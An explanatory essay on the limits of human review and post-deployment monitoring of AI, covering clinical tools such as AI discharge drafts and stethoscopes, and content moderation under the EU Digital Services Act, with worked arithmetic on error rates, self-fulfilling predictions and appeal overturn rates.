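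The physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They found missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that, left unedited, 88 of the drafts would have posed no risk of harm, 11 could have caused mild harm and one would likely have caused moderate harm.

Many of the omissions occurred because events happened after the system wrote the overnight draft, or because laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes it used. A physician who had been on the ward that day knew things that were missing from the system's input. Review is most useful in this situation, because the reviewer brings new information as well as a second opinion on the same text. Physicians can also catch these omissions easily, unlike the missing reasons in the rehabilitation clinician's summary.

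The pilot can't provide a catch rate, however, because the physicians themselves reported the errors. Any error they overlooked would be missing from both their feedback and their edits. The feedback was also mostly about drafts they had used. They commented on 40% of those but only 7% of the 165 they didn't use, and the worst drafts may well be among the unused ones that received no comment.

Physicians' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale during the pilot, although the time they saved was small and not statistically significant. Grolleau and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients. Reviews could also get worse, since physicians would have less time for each draft and know each patient less well.

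### When review makes good output worse

A reviewer's judgement limits the quality of their edits, and clinicians' own documents contain many errors. The London study of 1,294 discharge summaries compared clinicians' summaries with unreviewed AI drafts. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that assessors gave 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect clinical information, against 26.2% of the AI drafts. For follow-up plans and requested actions, the figures were 51.5% and 26.8%.

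Clinicians wrote their summaries during busy shifts, whereas the AI drafts came from a retrospective study, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the clinicians. But they would also be reviewing AI drafts during busy shifts. More than a quarter of the drafts reached that harm score, so reviewers would have plenty to correct. They could also make the drafts worse by replacing sound passages with the kind of text they would have written themselves.

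In the Seoul experiment, Song and colleagues divided their 50 cases by whether the emergency physicians had consulted another specialty. When the physicians had handled the patient alone, the edited notes were more clinically useful than the raw AI drafts. When they had consulted one or more specialists, the raw drafts were more useful than either the edited notes or the notes that physicians wrote by hand.

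One possible reason is that the consultation cases were more complicated, and physicians cutting the text for brevity removed details that a later reader would want. If so, the gain in conciseness didn't justify the lost detail in those cases. The subgroups are small, so the result suggests where to look for spoiling but doesn't prove that it occurred.

The physicians in Seoul also differed in how much of the draft they kept. Five of the six produced edited notes that were closer in wording to the AI's draft than to the notes they had written themselves an hour earlier. The sixth's edited notes were, if anything, slightly closer to the physician's own earlier notes. So even in one department with one tool, "human review" ranged from light polishing to a near-complete rewrite. Physicians who only polish a draft are more likely to leave the AI's errors in, while those who rewrite it are more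 likely to add their own.

Some clinicians reject AI output because they distrust it. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

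Physicians in the Pakistan trial made the opposite mistake, following wrong advice too readily. A physician can make both mistakes, trusting the AI when it offers a plausible wrong diagnosis and dismissing it when it correctly suggests something unexpected. In both cases, the physician lacks a reliable sign of when the AI is right. The Kyoto results show that teams can beat the AI alone, at least when the drafts leave a lot to improve and physicians spend several minutes on them.

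### When clinicians stop using the tool

A clinician can also stop using the system altogether. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TRICORDER, a large trial of one such system. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms then indicate whether the patient may have a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), or heart valve disease. All three algorithms had regulatory approval.

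Researchers randomly assigned 205 UK general practices, with about 1.55 million registered patients, either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscopes had not detected more heart failure than the others. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times as high (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease didn't rise significantly either.

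The doctors made little use of the device. The 96 practices that received it recorded 12,725 examinations by 972 users, which is about 13 per user in total, or two or three per practice each week. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or were using it only rarely, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. One of the lead researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article for Imperial College London, which led the trial, said this was because the device added extra steps to appointments and worked poorly with the practices' electronic records.

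False alarms may have contributed. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. One true case in every three flags can still be worthwhile for a serious and treatable disease, but each false alarm means further tests for the patient and more work for the practice.

A regulator who examined only the algorithms' accuracy would have had no reason to expect this result. A developer who monitored the recordings would have had none from doctors who had stopped using the device. Researchers found the low usage by counting examinations in every practice, and found its consequences by comparing diagnoses across all registered patients.

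It is still unclear whether the stethoscope would help if doctors used it more. Patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices, and 3.45 times as likely to be newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison isn't randomised. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and the comparison depends on how well they matched those patients with others. Doctors are more likely to use a stethoscope when they already suspect a heart problem, so some of these patients would probably have received the same diagnosis without the AI.

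## Do reviewers and outcomes reveal that an AI has got worse?

The doctors in the TRICORDER trial could tell that the AI stethoscope added steps to their appointments, but a drop in the accuracy of its algorithms would have been much less obvious. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several reasons why medical AI can get worse after a hospital starts using it, including new equipment, changes in clinical practice and a different mix of patients. These can affect performance even if the model is the same one the hospital tested.

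The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ (2026). The trade press article *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* advises hospitals to give clinicians a visible way to raise concerns about each tool, but this only helps if clinicians notice that something is wrong.

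A doctor can catch an AI's error by judging one case, but to notice that the AI has got worse, the doctor has to know roughly how often it used to be wrong and how often it is wrong now.

### A heart-sound AI that failed in steps

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system failing. Its 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten.

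Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong.

The participants did catch many of the individual errors. In the last ten cases, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants could only be right by overriding it. They did so 58% of the time, yet most of them didn't report that the AI had got worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who often override an AI system will also report the problem.

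Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It didn't help here. In the last ten cases, this group got 52% right, against 65% for participants who saw the recommendation first. That difference is a little under two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. The group that judged first was also no better at noticing the decline (eight of 24 reported it when asked, against ten of 24 in the other group).

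The most likely explanation is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI. They offer this tentatively because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

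An example shows how much evidence these participants may have had. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time unaided. If the AI is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, the two will disagree on 30% of cases. If the AI then starts getting every case wrong, they will disagree on 75%. A doctor who assumes each disagreement is their own mistake could miss even that increase, but software that recorded the doctor's first answers would make it easy to see. So asking doctors to judge first may be useful to a hospital even if it doesn't help the doctors.

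In practice, a decline will often be slower and harder to notice than this one, and doctors will be busier, though they will know much more about the patient than they could learn from a recording. The last ten cases are also hard to interpret because each sound was paired with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the result came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong advice.

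### What doctors learn from watching patients recover

Participants in that experiment got no feedback during the sequence on whether their answers were right. Doctors on a ward often find out how their patients fare, and might learn from this that the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with two groups of doctors recruited online.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug that was still in development. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and didn't work for anyone in the other. After each decision, the doctor immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness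 for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors in the analysis | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
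| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels, and the results seemed to confirm that the labels were right. On the averages in the table, a doctor with the effective drug treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 of the 30 recover. The same doctor treated about 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients and saw 14 recover. The "highly sensitive" group had five more recoveries, as the AI had predicted, but only because the doctor had treated more people in that group.

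A doctor would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups to test the label, and the recovery rate was 70% in both. The doctor would also have needed enough untreated patients to judge how well the drug worked, but the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

With the useless drug, about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did. But the average doctor saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, and only about eight "lowly sensitive" ones. People who often see a treatment followed by a recovery tend to conclude that the treatment caused the recovery, which psychologists call a causal illusion. The tendency is stronger when most patients would have recovered anyway.

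Doctors who gave the drug to more of their "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it more effective for those patients (correlation 0.40 for the effective drug and 0.57 for the useless one). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since doctors who already thought the drug worked may have prescribed it more.

In a real hospital, following these labels would harm patients. With the effective drug, the average doctor left about 13 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven of them would have recovered if treated but didn't. The same was true of one or two "highly sensitive" patients. Choosing sceptical doctors might not prevent this, because neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

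It is unclear how much the result depends on AI. The same researchers had earlier given the task to members of the public, without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. The doctors also had no other information, such as a medical history, and no reason at the start to doubt the labels. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the findings to real decisions, where doctors have more information and more than two options.

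### Results that nobody collects

A hospital can pool results from thousands of patients, more than any one doctor can remember. But the pooled data can mislead in the same way if the AI affects which results exist.

In the selective labels problem, an overseer learns the true answer only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them. Or suppose an AI system decides which of 1,000 patients a year get a heart scan, and only a scan can confirm the disease. The system then gets worse:

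| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients flagged and scanned | 150 | 100 |
| Scans that confirm the disease | 80 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 53% | 60% |
| Patients with the disease who get no scan | 20 | 40 |

The hospital can calculate that a larger share of flags are now correct, but it can't tell that the number of missed patients has doubled, because nobody scanned them. Some will return later with symptoms, but perhaps to a different hospital, where staff may have no reason to connect the illness with an AI decision made a year earlier.

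Review by doctors only partly solves this. A doctor who orders a scan for a patient the AI didn't flag produces a result that would otherwise not exist. But doctors will choose the patients who worry them, so the results provide little information about those who seem well to both the doctor and the AI.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even complete outcome data can mislead when people's response to a prediction changes the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will probably return to hospital can lead to extra care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death.

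van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how a model can do harm while its predictions look better. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating exactly the patients who would benefit.

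In an invented example of what would happen to the model's accuracy, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. All 200 used to get radiotherapy. The model predicts that those with slow-growing tumours will survive six months and the others won't.

- **Before the model,** 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive. The model's prediction is right for 60 patients in each group, or 60% overall.
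- **With the model in use,** the slow-growing group does as well as before, but only 20 of the fast-growing group survive without treatment. The prediction is now right for 60 patients in one group and 80 in the other, or 70% overall.

Twenty more patients die, but accuracy rises by ten percentage points. The area under the curve (AUC) also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

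The opposite happens when a prediction leads people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and ten of 100 low-risk patients used to return to hospital. A model that predicts a return for everyone in the high-risk group and no one in the low-risk group is right 65% of the time. The hospital then gives the high-risk group extra follow-up, and only ten of them return. Total readmissions fall from 50 to 20, but the model's accuracy falls to 50%. A manager who looked only at accuracy might withdraw the model even though it was working well.

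Retraining the model could also undo the benefit. High-risk patients look as safe as everyone else in the new data, so an updated model might stop flagging them, and they would lose the follow-up that was keeping them out of hospital. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites work by Liley and colleagues showing that naive updating can make a model worse in this kind of situation.

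Whether better accuracy is good news therefore depends on what the hospital did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
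| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row of the table and the readmission example in the top row. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table shows the risk of reading too much into an AUC but can't serve as a general test.

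Calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, has a related problem. In the same simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated only if it doesn't change outcomes, either because the same patients get treatment as before or because the treatment has no effect on those for whom the policy changed. A useful model therefore loses its calibration.

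The direction of the error is more informative. It is worrying if fewer patients survive than predicted, as in the radiotherapy example, and encouraging if fewer are readmitted than predicted. But either result could also come from a change in how ill patients are when they arrive.

Finding out whether predictions change outcomes takes an experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. If the outcome occurs with probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, then in their simplest model the minimum number of cases for each prediction, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

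*N* = 3.84 × (2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²) / (2(*a* − *b*)²)

Testing for a difference between 20% and 40% takes about 40 cases per prediction, but testing for one between 20% and 21% takes about 12,500, and even then the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Few hospitals would tell doctors at random that a patient is likely to die, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such experiments can be unethical.

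A more acceptable design is to choose at random which clinicians get the real model and then compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test, and TRICORDER did something similar with whole practices. But a trial that ends after a year can't detect a decline in the following year.

A hospital can also run a model silently, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes as logging its outputs without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. A hidden prediction can't change what happens to the patient, so the hospital gets a fairer measure of the model's accuracy, but it learns nothing about how doctors would respond to the predictions. Selective labels remain a problem because doctors still decide who gets a scan.

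### Vigilance when errors are rare

A better AI may also make its reviewers less able to notice when it fails, partly because its failures are rarer and people miss rare things more often. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

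If reviewers behaved in the same way, cutting an AI's error rate from 10% to 1% would still reduce the errors they miss in 1,000 outputs from 16 to three. But if the AI later got worse and its error rate returned to 10% while reviewers still missed 30% of errors, 30 would get through instead of 16.

It is unclear how far this applies to clinicians who review AI output. The volunteers weren't professionals, and reading a medical summary involves more than looking for one kind of object. Reviewers might also become more alert after finding a few errors. The heart-sound experiment can't settle the question, because the AI was wrong in one of the first ten cases and never had a long period of near-perfect performance.

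Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. The best-known evidence is an observational study of colonoscopy doctors in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, cited by Schlicker and colleagues). After their centres introduced AI to help find polyps, the doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. That is a worrying drop over a short period, but the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The study also measured only how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes.

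Still, losing skill and following wrong advice are probably related. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with false AI suggestions on mammograms, in which very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the affected images correctly and inexperienced ones only 19.8%. Doctors who lose skill, or never acquire it, may follow wrong advice more often.

The evidence for heart sounds is weaker. *Chest auscultation* warns that clinicians who rely on smart stethoscopes may never learn to interpret what they hear, but notes that their performance was declining before these devices arrived. It also suggests that clinicians could improve by comparing their own judgement with the AI's. They would have to keep forming their own judgement to do this, which may be a better reason for cognitive forcing than the hope that it will help them notice a failing system.

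### How much checking continues after launch

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases. Published studies contain little evidence that they do so. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

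The title of Yesil's article goes further than this evidence supports. A study may not mention a hospital's routine arrangements, so "none reported" doesn't mean none existed. Even if none of the 12 had such a mechanism, the sample is so small that about one in five deployments overall could still have one.

Checks on patient outcomes also seem to be rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search would have missed any evaluation that a hospital or company kept private.

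Records of what reviewers do would be easier to collect. Yet *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that none of its 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Only three reported errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as software glitches and poor images. Override rates are as ambiguous as correction logs, but a sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate, and it would appear in the records even if no individual doctor had noticed a change.

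## What does a content moderation pipeline record, and what escapes it?

Few studies of clinical AI report how often staff override it. Large online platforms publish far more about their moderation because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. They have to tell users why they removed a post, let them appeal, and publish how many appeals succeeded. These records cover hundreds of millions of decisions, but they contain much more information about posts that platforms removed than about posts they wrongly left up.

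### From score to decision

Suppose one user quotes a racist insult to criticise it, and another attacks the same group in coded language with no insulting words. The platform runs both posts through a classifier, a model that scores how likely each is to be hate speech.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial classifiers, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, with more than five million queries. All five tended to miss implicit hate speech and to flag counter-speech, which challenges hate speech but often resembles it. They frequently treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate. At least two of the models dated from 2023, so current ones may do better. But a classifier with these weaknesses might score the quoted insult 0.97 and the coded attack 0.20.

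The platform decides what happens at each score. Suppose it automatically removes posts that score above 0.95, sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to human moderators, and leaves the rest alone. It would then remove the quoted insult and leave the coded attack up without a moderator reading either. Lowering the 0.60 threshold to 0.15 would send the coded attack to a moderator, along with many harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that suppliers give their customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

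Moderators may not have time to read everything in their queue, so the platform also has to rank it, perhaps by score or by how many people are likely to see each post. If 10,000 posts arrive in a day and moderators can read 6,000, the ranking determines which 4,000 wait. Other users can't tell a waiting post from one that a moderator has approved.

When a moderator opens a post, the software may display the classifier's label next to it. This can cause automation bias. It also makes the log harder to interpret, because the log records a removal the same way whether the moderator judged the post independently or just accepted the label.

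| Step | Typical record | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier scores the post | Score and model version | The platform |
| Software acts above a threshold | The action and the rule applied | The platform |
| Software ranks the review queue | Position and waiting time | The platform |
| Moderator decides | The decision, and perhaps the label on screen | The platform |
| Platform notifies the user | A statement of reasons | The user; the public gets a version without the post |
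| User appeals to the platform | The complaint and its outcome | The user and the platform; the public gets totals |
| User goes to an outside dispute body | The case file and the decision | The user, the platform and the dispute body; the public gets totals and selected cases |

Outsiders get some further information from the largest platforms, which must publish yearly assessments of the risks their services pose and reports by independent auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built an AI search tool for them. The DSA also gives researchers a right to request data, but they have had considerable trouble using that right.

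### Posts left up leave few records

The user who quoted the insult should receive a statement of reasons explaining which rule the platform applied and how to appeal. (The DSA makes some exceptions, such as for bulk spam.) The people insulted in coded language receive nothing and may not know that the post exists. The platform has recorded a low score for that post but has made no decision that it must explain.

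If a platform misses a harmful post, it has no record of the problem unless somebody reports the post. Even then, if the platform decides to leave the post up, the public database gets no entry, because the law requires a statement of reasons only when a platform restricts something. The database can therefore include wrongful removals but not harmful posts that the platform left up.

The number of reports also depends on how hard it is to make one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, and saw prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. The European Commission made a set of Meta's promises binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta now has four months to remove those prompts and bring the tool within two clicks.

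As a result, reports of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram may well rise in 2027. The easier form could account for the whole increase, so a regulator should be careful about concluding that there is more illegal content or that Meta's classifiers have got worse.

### 630 million records without the posts

Platforms publish moderation data mainly as individual statements of reasons, which they send to a public Transparency Database, and as totals in transparency reports. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the largest platforms must publish these reports twice a year and, since July 2025, in a standard format.

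*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025. The 630 million database records collected for the study hold only metadata, such as the grounds for the decision, the type of content and whether the platform used automation. The records don't include or identify the posts, so an outsider can count removals by category but can't check whether any particular removal was right.

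The two sources should describe the same decisions, but they often disagree. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its own rules.

| Platform | Transparency Database | Transparency report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
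| X | None | 20.9 million |

Platforms' reports and database records also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked none of their 237 million database records as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database, while reporting very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. TikTok was more consistent, and marked 91% of its records as fully automated.

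An overseer therefore often can't tell from the public record whether a human reviewer was involved. Some of the conflict may come from vague definitions, since "partly automated" could describe a moderator who investigates a flagged post for ten minutes or one who confirms the AI's label in two seconds. The Commission discussed the inconsistencies with platforms on 2 December 2026.

Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated systems are, including their recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system identifies. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, Instagram reported 73%, and YouTube reported 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The other five platforms reported 87% or more.

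YouTube's figures for user content show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. The company reported 98.9% accuracy, and 86% of the content its system flagged broke the rules. If these figures and the recall all describe the same content, only about 1.1% of it broke the rules, or roughly 10,800 items in a million. The system would have flagged about 19 of those million items, 16 of them correctly, and missed nearly all the rule-breaking ones, so its accuracy would have been about the same if it had flagged nothing.

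YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have used an unusual definition. Outsiders can't check this, because measuring recall means looking for rule-breaking content among posts the system left alone, and those posts aren't in the database.

### What an overturn rate says about all decisions

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. If those reversals were right, nearly 50 million of the original decisions were wrong and would have stood if nobody had complained. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms, not the law, so "wrong" here mostly means wrong under the platform's own rules.

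Platforms differ widely in how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' reports that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online retailer SHEIN. YouTube may have made better initial decisions, or it may be less willing to change them. A platform that reviews its own decision may also apply the same rules and tools and repeat its mistake.

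To see what such a rate says about all decisions, let *a* be the share of decisions that users appeal, *r* the overturn rate, and *u* the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. If every reversal is right and every upheld decision was correct, then:

overall error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Suppose users appeal 1% of decisions and win 30% of those appeals. The appealed decisions then add 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. The 99% that nobody appealed could all be correct or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.3%.

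| Error rate among decisions nobody appealed (*u*) | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 99.3% |

An error rate of 99.3% is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people who don't appeal. A natural one is that the decisions they accept are wrong no more often than the ones others appeal, since people with a good case have more reason to complain. That lowers the maximum to 30%, which still leaves a hundredfold range. The assumption could also be false. A spammer might use software to appeal every removal, while the user who quoted the insult might not understand the notice and give up.

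TikTok reported 15.4 million complaints and 258.7 million actions on its own initiative, which would mean that users appealed about 6% of its decisions. With an overturn rate of 46.2%, the overall error rate would be between 2.8% and 96.8%. If we instead use the 169.2 million actions in the database, the appeal rate would be about 9% and the error rate between 4.2% and 95.1%. Both calculations are approximate, because some complaints concern earlier decisions or actions that began with a user's report.

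Changes in an overturn rate are also hard to interpret. Suppose a platform makes 50,000 wrong decisions a year, and users win 3,000 of their 10,000 appeals, or 30%. The platform then makes appealing easier, and users file 30,000 appeals and win 6,000. The overturn rate has fallen to 20% although the platform's decisions are no better, and twice as many users have had a mistake corrected. Meta's new commitments could have a similar effect, since users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files.

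Platforms can also restrict who appeals. According to Maynard, YouTube suspended users for "manifestly unfounded" complaints about 1.5 million times in the same half-year. Some of those users were presumably abusing the system, but any good case they had later would be missing from the appeal data.

The same arithmetic applies to appeals against insurance denials, but in moderation it has a further limit. The formula covers only decisions that a user could appeal, so even *u* excludes the coded attack that nobody reported.

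### When the outside reviewer can't see the post

Users who disagree with a platform can also go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Maynard counts only 14,989 disputes submitted to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally.

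Of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in that half-year, 85.5% went against the platform, up from 52%. Part of the increase may come from cases in which nobody reviewed the post. According to its *Transparency Report*, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

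Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre made 10,285 decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 88% of all cases, but 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The lower figure is better evidence about the quality of moderation, because a default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the content.

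Account suspensions caused most of the defaults. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed to decide fewer than 150 of them. In some cases the platform said it couldn't find the post. The centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which covers October 2025 to September 2026, adds that the centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google and received two.

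At this stage, a post left up is easier to review than one the platform removed, because the centre can open a public post without the platform's help. The centre saw the content in about two-thirds of its decisions about posts left up and about one-third of its decisions about removed posts. The coded attack may therefore get a proper independent review if somebody reports and disputes it, but the user who quoted the insult may win by default without anyone reading the post.

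The centre's overturn rates also depend heavily on who sends it cases. About half of the roughly 2,150 decisions it reviewed about posts left up came from three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech or for better media. The centre agreed with them 68% of the time. These organisations choose examples they think break the rules, so this rate is strong evidence of specific failures but weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly leave posts up.

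In the report covering the year to September 2026, the centre's overturn rate for content it saw rose from 59% to 74%. Scam cases explain only part of the rise. The centre began accepting disputes about fraud and scams in December 2025, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 86% for scam posts left up. These made up about 1,000 of the nearly 5,000 cases reviewed, and without them the overall rate would still be around 71%. The rest of the rise could come from worse moderation or from better-chosen cases, and the overturn rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

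Dispute bodies may also make mistakes or have incentives of their own. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out that all 11 certified bodies are currently free to users, while the platform pays regardless of the outcome. They argue that this rewards quantity over quality. Earlier laboratory research found that an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate, but users in that experiment paid a fee and got it back only if they won.

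Sullivan and colleagues run or take part in an industry working group on these disputes, so platforms have an interest in their argument. Their concern is still reasonable. Free disputes could attract weak cases, which would lower overturn rates, but bodies that compete for users may hesitate to rule against them, which would raise those rates.

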